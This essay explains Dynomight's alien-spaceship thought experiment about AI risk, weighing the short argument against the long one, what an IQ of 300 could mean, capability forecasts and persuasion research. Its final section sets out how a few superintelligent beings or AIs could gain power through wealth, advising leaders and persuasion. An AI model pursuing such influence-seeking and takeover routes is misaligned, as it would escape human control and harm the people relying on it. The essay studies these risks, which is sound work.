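# The alien-spaceship thought experiment about AI risk

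## The scenario and the argument built on it

The alien-spaceship thought experiment is a short argument for worrying about advanced artificial intelligence. A blogger who writes as Dynomight published it in October 2025 under the title "Y'all are over-complicating these AI-risk arguments". "AI risk" here means the worry that someone will build a system far more capable than any human, that the system will aim at things people don't want, and that nobody will be able to stop it. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Sam Altman, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Writers usually defend this worry with a chain of technical steps. Dynomight thought most of the chain was unnecessary and offered a story instead.

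In the thought experiment, a ship carrying 30 aliens is on its way to Earth. The aliens are small and weak, have no weapons, and carry no diseases. They breed at about the rate humans do, they bring no new technology, and no other ships are coming. The only other thing anyone knows about them is that each has an IQ of 300. The reader has to decide whether this is concerning.

### What the stipulations take away

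Nearly every detail of the scenario is meant to rule something out. People bring fears to any story about aliens, and not all of those fears come from films. The Space.com article *Could Extraterrestrials Really Invade Earth, and How?* opens with Stephen Hawking's warning that visitors from space could devastate humanity, though it adds that other experts see nothing to fear. Visitors who could do that would presumably arrive in large numbers and with better machines than ours.

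Dynomight's thirty aliens are too few to be an army, and they are so small and weak that a few police officers could overpower them all. They have no weapons on board, so they can't bombard Earth from orbit. They also carry no diseases. Fear of disease has a stronger historical basis than the other fears, because infections caused many of the deaths when Europeans reached the Americas, and nobody had to be clever or cruel for that to happen.

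The breeding rate removes the fear of being outnumbered. At 2% a year, which is close to the fastest the world's human population has ever grown, 30 aliens become about 220 in a century and need some four centuries to reach 100,000. The clause about technology removes the gap between muskets and spears, and it also leaves the aliens with nothing to sell on the day they land. (How they came to own a spaceship is a question one has to leave alone.)

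The remaining fear, a persistent one, is that the 30 aliens are scouts. frontpage reproduces a thread from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, in which one reader said that the 30 surely couldn't be the whole species and that this was "kinda alarming". Another had to point out that no more ships are coming.

In the scenario, the aliens have one advantage: they are much better at thinking than anyone on Earth. Their IQ of 300 is shorthand for this, not a measurable score, and it has to cover more than skill at puzzles. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, warns that excellent results on an IQ test can't justify assumptions about an AI's broader abilities. Dynomight's post, as readers quote it, concerns AI with "all human capabilities" that "wants things and does stuff and has relationships and makes long-term plans".

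Nobody in the story knows what the aliens want, and this matters as much as the number. Dynomight doesn't describe them as hostile or kind, and they could turn out to be the best thing that ever happened to humanity.

Some readers weren't worried by the aliens as described. One commenter in the frontpage thread cited their limits (only 30 of them, slow to breed, no edge in technology) and concluded, "I'm not even worried those aliens will take my job." The same reader thought AI was riskier than the aliens "in a lot of ways", and so found the comparison too mild. A comment thread isn't evidence of how most people would feel, but it shows that the reaction Dynomight counts on isn't universal.

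### The short argument

From the story Dynomight builds an argument that fits on an index card. In paraphrase, except for the words in quotation marks, it runs:

1. If aliens with an IQ of 300 were about to reach Earth, that would be concerning.
2. In the next few decades it is "entirely possible that AI with an IQ of 300 will arrive".
3. Nobody knows what such an AI would be like.
4. So its arrival is concerning too.

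The first premise is a report of a gut judgement about the ship, so you can tell whether you share it without any theory of minds or machines.

The second is about possibility. Some readers missed this straight away: the first comment in the frontpage thread dismissed the whole thing on the ground that current AI is "a fancy guessing algorithm". That may or may not be a fair description of the systems of 2025, but the premise concerns the next few decades. Another commenter put the point in the notation of probability. Let A be the arrival of AI this capable, and B a bad outcome. There are then two conversations to have, one about p(A) and the other about p(B|A), the chance of a bad outcome given that the AI arrives. The chance that both happen is the product:

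p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B|A)

The spaceship story is only about the second factor. It treats the arrival as certain so that the reader can think about what happens afterward. Premise 2 is about the first factor, and it is a modest claim. A third commenter suggested that people test their own view against a figure of 1% within 30 years.

The premise has since become harder to dismiss as eccentric. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in 2026 that "Superintelligence is arriving", meaning AI that far surpasses the best human minds in virtually every domain. His social media post is weak evidence that he is right, because it is a prediction and his company is trying to build such systems. It is better evidence that informed people regard superintelligence as possible, which is all premise 2 requires.

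A deeper objection is that "more intelligent than humans" doesn't name a single thing that could arrive. The psychologist Steven Pinker holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. Scott Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that his argument doesn't need a philosophical account of intelligence. He says GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, later models will be more intelligent still, and at some point they will surpass humans. That seems enough to support calling smarter-than-human AI "entirely possible", but it doesn't settle how wide the gap would be or what it would consist of.

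Premise 3 connects the two halves of the argument by extending the judgement about aliens to AI. It claims only that we would know as little about AI as about aliens. One commenter accepted this equivalence but concluded that we should ignore both, because nobody knows what intelligent aliens are like and so nobody can prepare for them. But being unable to prepare for something is a strange reason to be less concerned about it.

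Dynomight also conjectures that people who "truly accept" that AI of this kind may appear are "almost always at least somewhat worried", and that those who aren't worried almost never accept it. If so, people who disagree about AI risk mostly disagree about p(A). The thread gives this mixed support. The "guessing algorithm" reader fits the conjecture, but another reader disputed p(B|A) instead, arguing that even a superintelligent AI need not affect the world, because "300 IQ in a vacuum gets you nothing" without status or influence.

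### The long argument

The post contrasts this with the usual long argument for AI risk, which starts from the claim that AI capabilities will improve very fast. The next step is that "due to alignment difficulty and orthogonality, it will pursue dangerous convergent subgoals." These subgoals then give the AI "a decisive strategic advantage, making it uncontainable and resulting in catastrophe".

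Alignment is how closely a system's aims match what the people affected by it want. "Alignment difficulty" is the claim that engineers will struggle to achieve a good match.

The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of any level of intelligence could, in principle, pursue any ultimate goal. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *Orthogonality Thesis* with an alien that credibly offers us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many paperclips, even if we thought them pointless.

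Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different ultimate goals to want the same means, such as money, safety and influence. *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares them to drivers who are going to different places but almost all have to stop for fuel.

A decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a lead big enough for its holder to take control of the world against all opposition.

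Orthogonality means we can't count on an AI having decent goals just because it is very intelligent. Alignment difficulty means we can't count on its builders to give it decent goals either. Convergence means an AI with the wrong goals will probably seek power, whatever those goals are. And if progress is fast, the AI may get that power before anyone has time to react.

Published versions of the argument emphasize different steps. *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relies heavily on the first step, that AI progress won't stop at the human level and that systems with human-level generality will probably lead quickly to superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) allows for two outcomes, in which the AI either causes disaster quickly or gradually comes to control the future because power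 and resources flow towards whatever is most intelligent. The paper then lists gaps in the case, with the caveat that a gap may well be fillable.

A reader can reject the argument at any step. If someone gives fast progress, misaligned goals, power-seeking and loss of control an 80% chance each, granting the steps before it, the chance of all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. At 50% each, it is about 6%. This is a weaker refutation than it looks, because the calculation covers only one route to catastrophe and a 6% chance of the end of civilisation would still be alarming. But it explains why people who find every step fairly plausible can still reject the conclusion.

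The vocabulary is another obstacle. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin A List of Lethalities* tells readers who don't know what orthogonality and instrumental convergence are that they "need a different introduction than this one", which excludes most people. Linch (2026), in *Meta on the simplest case for AI catastrophe*, complains, much as Dynomight does, that articles on AI risk rely on insider jargon and digress to explain how they differ from other articles on the subject.

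### The fewest assumptions

Readers suggested improvements to the story. In the frontpage thread, one wanted robots that obey whoever made them without question. Another imagined a rich person setting up an industrial cloning operation for the aliens. A third proposed a billion immortal aliens with an IQ of 100 who willingly work as slaves. Any of these may be closer than the original story to what AI will be like, and the last is arguably closer to AI in 2025.

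Dynomight had already seen this kind of suggestion on Lemmy, another discussion site, when a thread turned to AI that could copy or improve itself. Dynomight agreed that copying would make the scenario more concerning but worried that it would also increase the "surface area of disagreement". For example, people who think AI will need too much computing power to multiply quickly would reject the whole comparison. Dynomight wanted "the scenario that requires the fewest assumptions, that's the hardest to dispute", rather than the most likely one.

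Dynomight makes the aliens as weak as the argument allows, because if weak aliens are worrying, strong ones are too. The number thirty is not an estimate of how many AI systems there will be, and nobody expects AI to reproduce the way people do. An objector therefore gains little by pointing out that AI would differ from the aliens in some way that makes it more dangerous. Only differences that make AI safer could hurt the argument.

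### Turning the knobs

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called stories like this one intuition pumps, meaning thought experiments built to draw a particular judgement out of the audience. He coined the phrase around 1980 in a reply to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook and produces fluent Chinese answers. Searle wanted his readers to conclude that no computer understands anything merely by running a program. Dennett thought the story led them to that conclusion by obscuring certain details.

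Dennett didn't think intuition pumps were bad in themselves. A commenter on *That Alien Message The Animation*, a film of an older alien story, called it a poor analogy but a decent intuition pump. Dennett advised treating a story as a device with knobs, an idea he credited to Douglas Hofstadter. The reader changes one detail, keeps the others fixed, and sees if the intuition survives. If it vanishes after a change that shouldn't matter, the story is misleading.

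What follows is armchair judgement, which is all that an intuition pump ever supplies, and readers may find that their own needles move differently.

Start with the number, and send one alien instead of 30. The worry drops a good deal. A lone alien presumably can't breed. It has no colleagues to share work with or to carry on after its death, and a government could have people watching it at every hour of the day. Some unease remains, mostly about what it might talk its watchers into. So numbers carry some of the weight, which is what one of the readers on Lemmy thought: he expected things to be "probably fine" for two hundred years, with the risk growing as the alien population neared 100,000. (At human rates of breeding he could have given them twice as long.)

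If the number of aliens goes back to 30 and their IQ drops to 150, the worry nearly disappears. On the usual scale, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about one person in 2,300 scores 150 or more, or roughly three and a half million people alive today. Thirty aliens at that level would fascinate biologists and cause problems for diplomats, but it is hard to see how they would be a threat.

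This result helps answer a commenter in the frontpage thread, who objected that the metaphor carries a lot of unstated symbolism because our culture links alien invasions with mass slaughter. If the word "alien" caused the fear, the fear should remain when the visitors' IQ is cut from 300 to 150, since they are just as alien. It mostly goes away, so the gap in ability is what causes it, as Dynomight says.

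Varying the aliens' IQ, though, doesn't show which abilities matter. Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, a 2026 essay against a similar comparison (humans are to AI as gorillas are to humans), objects that the word "smarter" combines several separate claims. Being better at a task is treated as being generally smarter, which is then treated as being able to pursue a future of one's own choosing. The same objection can be made against the spaceship story, because people can feel uneasy about the ship without having to say whether the aliens' science, planning or skill at persuasion worries them.

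The last change is to the timing. Suppose the ship landed ten years ago and nothing terrible has happened since. That is reassuring, because ten years of conduct is some evidence about what the aliens want, though beings that clever might have reasons to behave well while they are weak. But they have also had ten years to learn our languages, earn money and make friends. One commenter in the frontpage thread imagined the aliens running Dell by then and crushing its competitors with chips of their own design. This change can therefore make the aliens seem more or less dangerous, depending on what they own, who relies on them and whether anyone could still refuse them, all of which the new version would have to specify. The original avoids these questions because it is set before the landing, when the aliens have no track record and people can still decide how to receive the ship.

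### "Concerning" and "probably catastrophic"

The short argument concludes only that there is reason for concern, a much weaker claim than the long argument's conclusion of catastrophe. Comparing the two on simplicity alone ignores this difference.

Something is concerning if the chance of a bad outcome is too large to ignore, even if that chance is far below 50%. You can find a lump concerning and still think it is probably benign. To reject the short argument's conclusion, a reader has to be willing to say that the aliens' arrival "would definitely be fine", and very few people will say that.

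The Lemmy reader who gave the aliens two hundred years thought they would *probably* be fine, so he accepted the argument's conclusion without being especially alarmed by it. He also complained that comparing zero risk with more than zero was "too black and white", because there is always some risk of anything. Dynomight agreed with him, called the argument "fine as an intellectual exercise", and said that a case for particular policies would need a proper comparison of risks and rewards. Dynomight thinks the risk is "quite large", but added that this "definitely is not implied by the minimal argument".

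It is a candid answer, and it guards against a common move in this debate, which is to defend a modest claim and then proceed as if one had defended a bold one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a motte and bailey. The modest claim is that a highly intelligent AI could, in theory, have bad goals. A bolder one is that there is a substantial chance it will, so caution is wise until we can be very confident otherwise. The boldest is that intelligence and motivation have almost nothing to do with each other, so alignment is extremely unlikely to succeed. The word "concerning" roughly fits the first two claims, but it is vague enough that its meaning can shift.

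Other short arguments about AI risk reach similarly modest conclusions. *The bone-simple case for AI X-risk* claims only "a prima facie case for worry", and says the rest depends on questions on which people differ widely, such as what human intelligence is and whether AI is sufficiently like it.

*The Problem* quotes Hinton as saying that if he were advising governments, he would put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years at 10%. It also quotes him as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%. Both figures are concerning, but only the second means that disaster is more likely than not. Someone who accepts every premise of the short argument could settle on either figure, or on one well below both.

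## What an IQ of 300 could mean

An IQ score shows how a person's test result ranks against those of a sample of people of about the same age. Psychologists convert that rank to a scale on which the average is 100 and each standard deviation (the usual measure of how spread out results are) is 15 points. A score of 115 is therefore higher than about 84% of people's scores, and 130 is higher than about 98%. Psychologists can rank people this way without agreeing on what intelligence is.

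Early testers calculated IQ differently, dividing a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplying by 100. By that method, a four-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old had an IQ of 300, which would be impressive but not alarming. The ratio makes no sense for adults, since a 40-year-old would need the mental age of a 120-year-old to score 300. David Wechsler's tests made the ranking method popular, and testers now use it for both children and adults.

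### The arithmetic of 300

On the modern scale, the aliens' distance from the human average is

z = (300 − 100) / 15 ≈ 13.3 standard deviations.

If scores follow the bell curve that IQ scales are based on, about 7 in 10^41 people would have an IQ of 300 or higher. You would need something like 10^30 planets, each with as many people as Earth, to expect one such person. The highest scorer among 8 billion people would have an IQ near 195, about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean. Among the hundred billion or so people who have ever lived, the highest IQ would be about 201.

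Real IQ tests stop well below 300. The DAS-II, a test battery for children, has norms based on 3,480 children and gives scores up to 170. In a sample of that size, you would expect the top child to score about 152, so any score much higher than that depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. Scores also vary from test to test. One pupil got 102, 116 and 124 on three standard tests. Guinness dropped its record for the highest IQ in 1990 because very high scores are so unreliable. Christopher Langan, one of the people it had listed, qualified with an untimed test that he gave himself.

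IQ scores rank people but don't measure amounts of intelligence, so an IQ of 300 wouldn't mean being twice as clever as someone with an IQ of 150.

Giving an IQ to an alien or a machine raises another problem. The score is informative about people because human abilities tend to go together. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in unrelated ones, and he proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain it. Because of this correlation, a tester can measure how well someone handles patterns and vocabulary and make a decent guess about their other abilities. A mind with a different history may not have the same correlation. A chess program, for example, can beat every human at chess and be unable to do anything else.

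So 300 can only be shorthand for "far beyond any human", and most readers take it that way without doing the sum.

### Better descriptions of the gap

One reader in the frontpage thread thought "the 300 IQ thing isn't even a major point to the argument", because it was enough that the machines could carry out complex tasks unattended. The statistician I. J. Good didn't use IQ either. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes his definition of an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition conveys the size of the gap without a made-up number, but it leaves open what surpassing those activities would involve.

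Speed is the easiest kind to picture. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to a chapter by Nick Bostrom, describes a "speed superintelligence" as a mind that does what a human does, only faster, so the outside world seems very slow to it. Scientific American gives the example of a mind that works out general relativity within an hour. Einstein needed about eight years, so this mind would be about 70,000 times faster. *The Problem* points out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, although a neuron does much more work per firing than a transistor does per switch.

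Speed alone is of limited use. A mediocre physicist who thinks 70,000 times faster will mostly produce mediocre physics sooner, and will still have to wait for experiments. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, criticizes "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of thinking power holds progress back. For example, nobody can discover how cells age just by studying the existing papers.

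Breadth is the number of different kinds of task that someone does well. Human experts are narrow. Plenty of people are in the top tenth of lawyers, chemists, programmers or salespeople, but nobody is in the top tenth of all four professions. A system that ranked in the top tenth of all four would have more breadth than any human, even if none of its individual skills were superhuman.

An IQ of 300 could also mean better judgement. People generally seem to use the term for choosing the right problem, noticing early that a plan is failing, and drawing the correct conclusion from little evidence. This is probably closest to what people have in mind when they imagine the aliens. It is also the hardest to measure, because it often takes years to learn whether a judgement was good, and luck also affects the outcome.

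The last measure is the length of task that someone can finish unaided. This depends heavily on reliability, because small errors add up. Suppose a worker gets each step right 99% of the time and never catches its own mistakes. It will finish a ten-step job about 90% of the time (0.99^10), but a 500-step job less than 1% of the time (0.99^500). To do long jobs, it has to notice and repair its errors. *The Problem* adds that it has to change its plans when something gets in the way and keep pursuing the original objective.

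The aliens in the spaceship scenario don't have to think faster than humans. Thirty aliens who thought at our pace, but far better, would be just as strange a prospect. Their abilities do have to be broad, since aliens who were brilliant at number theory and ordinary at everything else would matter little outside that field. They also need good judgement, and they need to be able to carry out long tasks, because beings who lost track of every project within hours could hardly complete a plan that took years.

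### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

Kelly makes the more basic objection that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because "intelligence is not a single dimension." People imagine a ladder with mice near the bottom, Einstein higher up and AI about to pass him. Kelly asks them to try ranking animals such as an octopus, a squirrel, a parrot and a gorilla by intelligence. No scientific evidence supports any such order. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do.

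In *Call Them Artificial Aliens*, Kelly (2015) wrote that human intelligence occupies "only a small corner" of the kinds that are possible. He expects AI to be alien and thinks this will be its main benefit, because it will solve problems by thinking in ways that we don't.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species" and compare it instead with electricity and the internet. According to Fast Feed's *Here’s why we need to start thinking of AI as “normal”*, they also consider "superintelligence" an incoherent term that people should avoid.

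Kelly is right that there is no single scale of intelligence, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who disagrees with him about AI risk, concedes this. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell accepts that nobody can rank all humans in strict order of intelligence, and says it is quite meaningless to compare the intelligence of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, with that of Google's search engine. He still thinks superintelligent AI is worth worrying about. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) recounts that Russell's book puts the worst arguments by AI researchers under the heading "Instantly Regrettable Remarks" and treats Kelly's a little less harshly, in a section of its own.

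The best answer to Kelly is a baseball analogy in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Playing center field takes several separate skills, such as running, throwing and hitting. The post's writer is still certain that every major league center fielder is vastly better than he is, because each of them beats him at every skill.

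The same idea works for minds in general. We can describe each mind by a list of scores, one for each kind of task, so that A is (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) and B is (b₁, b₂, …, bₙ). We then define A as smarter than B if aᵢ > bᵢ for every i. Most pairs of minds, including the squirrel and the gorilla, can't be ranked this way, but "smarter than" is still meaningful because some pairs can.

A commenter on the CITP post fairly objected that we can identify and measure the component skills of a center fielder, but it isn't clear that we can do the same for intelligence. The spaceship scenario mostly avoids this problem because it only requires the aliens to be better than humans at most of the tasks that bring influence, such as earning money, persuading people, inventing things that others want to buy and finding weak points in a computer system or a law. They could still be bad at unrelated tasks such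 as singing. We already measure many of the relevant skills through profits, votes and patents. The scenario also avoids Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to the word "superintelligence", since this version of the claim doesn't use it.

Kelly's remaining argument is a prediction, and it is better than his argument about meaning. He predicts that no single system will ever do everything we do better than we do it, because engineering involves trade-offs and a tool that does many things does none of them very well. Machines as a class have outdone human muscles for two centuries, but still no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

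A sceptic might say that Kelly's trade-off between generality and performance offers little reassurance, because it holds only for a given level of resources. A phone takes worse pictures than a professional camera made in the same year, but better ones than many cameras from 1995, and it is also a map and a telephone. A general AI would lose to specialised programs at their own specialities, but it would only have to beat people, whose mental resources are fixed. Kelly's rule also looked stronger in 2017, when most AI products did one thing, than it does now that the same model writes software, translates and drafts contracts.

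Kelly also asks what evidence we have that the limit of intelligence isn't us. *The Problem* offers some. The human birth canal can widen only so far before it interferes with walking, and this limited the size of our brains regardless of how intelligent a mind can be. Within a year, Go AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest, so the best human players were far below the highest possible level of skill. But Go is a closed game with a clear winner, and a program can practise it millions of times against itself. A program can't practise running a company or negotiating a treaty that way, so Go is weaker evidence about those tasks.

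### Whether such AI could arrive within decades

In 2017, Kelly could fairly write in The Technium that there was no evidence of AI getting exponentially smarter and no agreed way to measure it. There is now at least one curve of roughly the kind he asked for, which tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements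 above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

These numbers are easy to overinterpret. A horizon of 16 hours means a 50% chance of success on a task of that length, and most of METR's tasks involve software, which AI is unusually good at. The aliens would also need a much longer horizon, because gaining influence over a civilisation would take far more than two working days.

The other informative test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, all of which humans can solve. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published in September 2026, reports two scores for that model: 62.7% with the foundation's standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a set-up that uses OpenAI's own features for managing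 what the model keeps in view. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison and doesn't claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

Either way, the rise since March is enormous. But the 37-point difference between the set-ups makes it hard to say how intelligent "the model" is, because so much of the score depends on the software around it. The models' abilities are also uneven. With the standard set-up, a leading model still fell well short on a test that people can complete, in the same year that another could do software jobs that take a skilled person two days. *The Problem* predicted this sort of "strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills" in AI that is still weak overall. Neither test provides much evidence about judgement over months or years.

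Going from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year, about 2,000 hours, requires seven doublings. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), by the AI Futures forecasters Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, estimates one doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. If that trend holds from March 2026, when METR evaluated Mythos Preview, AI would reach year-long tasks in the second half of 2028. That date is simple arithmetic, not the forecasters' own prediction. A commenter in the frontpage thread didn't "fully buy the idea that you can just naively extrapolate", and seven doublings is a long way to extend the trend past the point where the measurements stop working.

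The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published *The Problem*, is among the groups that expect superhuman AI soonest. In 2025 it would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said it would be "moderately surprised" if such AI were still two decades away. When Kelly asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil for evidence of exponential progress, Kurzweil told him that machines were only a few "levels" from matching the neocortex and that his own date of 2029 still looked comfortable.

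The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts gives much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. If it arrives by then, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an excellent record at prediction. To qualify, an AI has to outdo a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

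Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern AI, doubts that large language models, the technology behind current chatbots, will lead to human-level intelligence. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) quotes him as calling them "not a viable path" to it. If he is right, the METR curve will probably flatten before AI reaches that level. But his claim is about one method, and "the next few decades" leaves time for people to find another.

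The panel's numbers are the most useful for testing the premise because its members don't predict an imminent arrival. They give general intelligence an 80% chance of arriving this century, with half of that falling before 2050, which makes about 40% by 2050. This is only a rough figure, since a group's medians can't strictly be multiplied. The spaceship scenario also requires more than the panel's definition of general intelligence, because the aliens are far beyond the best humans and the panel's AI need only beat very good ones. Even if there is just a one in ten chance that such an AI would lead to something on the aliens' level within a few years, that still leaves about 4%, which is enough to make the premise "entirely possible".

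## How thirty weak beings could gain power over billions

Thirty aliens that breed slowly could not gain power over billions of humans through numbers alone, and this is the most common objection to the spaceship scenario.

If the aliens' population grows at 2% a year, then after t years there are

N(t) = 30 × 1.02^t

of them. After 200 years that is about 1,600 aliens, enough to fill a large secondary school. They would need roughly 980 years to match today's human population. Any power they gain within a few lifetimes has to come from what each of them can do.

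The Lemmy reader who expected two hundred years without trouble also told Dynomight that by then humans would probably have modified both themselves and the aliens to be about equally capable. That is reassuring only if the aliens' influence grows as slowly as their population.

Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) considers a similar objection. Humans keep lions in zoos and have hunted them close to extinction, but lions would tear apart a lone human who had no materials, so a lone superintelligence might seem to pose little threat. Alexander answers that it would have all of human civilisation around it to use. A human among lions can't hire them or borrow money from them. The aliens wouldn't have to build their own industry, because they would land among people who already have one and are happy to do business.

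Suppose, then, that the aliens want influence for some reason. They can get it only by having humans do things for them.

### Getting rich

The obvious first step for the aliens would be to sell something. They bring no new technology, but they could invent some after landing and profit from it without factories. The British company Arm, for example, grew large by designing chips and licensing the designs to manufacturers. The aliens would need the right to own property and sign contracts, which a government could refuse them.

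Inventors also keep little of the value their inventions create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured about 2.2% of the value of their innovations, while most of the rest went to consumers. At that rate, an invention worth $1 trillion to the world would earn the aliens $22 billion. The other $978 billion would go to other people, which limits the aliens' wealth but gives everyone else a reason to leave them alone.

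Trading on financial markets needs even less equipment. The best-known record belongs to Medallion, a fund run by the mathematicians and physicists of Renaissance Technologies. Gregory Zuckerman reports in *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) that it returned an average of 66% a year before fees between 1988 and 2018. If the aliens started with $1 million, perhaps from a book deal, and matched this for 20 years, they would have

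$1 million × 1.66^20 ≈ $25 billion.

Medallion's investors received about 39% a year after fees, which would turn $1 million into only about $725 million. The aliens would be managing their own money and wouldn't pay these fees, so the higher figure is fairer. However, returns that vary from year to year compound a little more slowly than steady returns with the same average.

But Medallion couldn't grow like this. It profits from small errors in prices, and a fund that trades too much moves the prices against itself. Renaissance therefore pays out the profits and has kept the fund at around $10 billion. With the same cap, the aliens would stop compounding after about 18 years and then earn a steady $6.6 billion a year. After 20 years they would have about $22 billion, not much less than without the cap. After 30 years they would have $88 billion, instead of the $4 trillion the uncapped formula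 gives.

Alexander's example is Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, who posted a design to an internet forum and became a multibillionaire. Alexander calls this a lower bound on what a superintelligent programmer with internet access could do. That seems too strong, since many brilliant programmers have posted designs to forums without getting rich. Nakamoto does show that a person can make a fortune without revealing their identity, which would help aliens who needed to hide theirs.

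A fortune still wouldn't give the aliens power over billions of people. The US federal government spends $25 billion in less than a day and a half. Governments can also seize a fortune or imprison its owner. Russian police arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then the country's richest man, in 2003, and he spent the next ten years in prison. Rich aliens would therefore need allies who had other kinds of power besides money.

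### Advising the powerful

An alien could work for a president or the head of a large company. At first its advice would be a curiosity. If the advice kept turning out well, ignoring it would start to look reckless, and rivals would want an alien of their own. Eventually the leader might no longer be able to follow the alien's reasoning and would approve whatever it recommended, so the alien would make most of the decisions even though the leader kept the title.

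Gaining influence through good advice works best where results come quickly. A trader finds out within weeks whether a tip was good, but an education policy may take ten years to show results, and the president who adopted it will have left office by then. Patrons also reject good advice out of pride or because their voters would hate it. A government that has an alien to itself may also keep it under guard and read its letters.

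In the frontpage thread, one commenter imagined an AI that wins at politics the way a skilled human always beats the computer players in the strategy game *Civilization V*. He saw no limit to how badly that could go. But a *Civilization* player controls a country from the first turn, whereas an adviser needs someone in power to invite it in first.

### Talking people into things

Persuasion matters for all these routes, and there is now good evidence on how well AI does it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a human or an AI that tried to change their mind, and rated the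 proposal again. They were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

These are the average shifts in attitude compared with the control group:

| Persuaders | Number | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
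| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | about 13 to 14 |

The researchers tried to give the humans a good chance. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

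The AI won largely by saying more. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7). The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how much people changed their views than the number of accurate claims.

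This is more worrying for AI than for aliens. If the aliens talk at our pace, the experiment gives no reason to think they would out-argue a debating champion. It doesn't rule this out either, because its models were far less capable than the aliens are supposed to be.

In a fourth experiment, participants could give any share of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. The AI raised donations by 21 pence on average and the canvassers by about 7 pence. Because a pound is a small sum, the result is little evidence of whether people would hand over a company.

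The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

Thirty aliens would also have too little time to talk to everyone individually. If each held 14-minute conversations for eight hours a day without a day off, together they would have about 375,000 conversations a year. At that rate, talking to every adult on Earth once would take well over ten thousand years. They would have to broadcast, or talk often to the few people whose opinions matter most.

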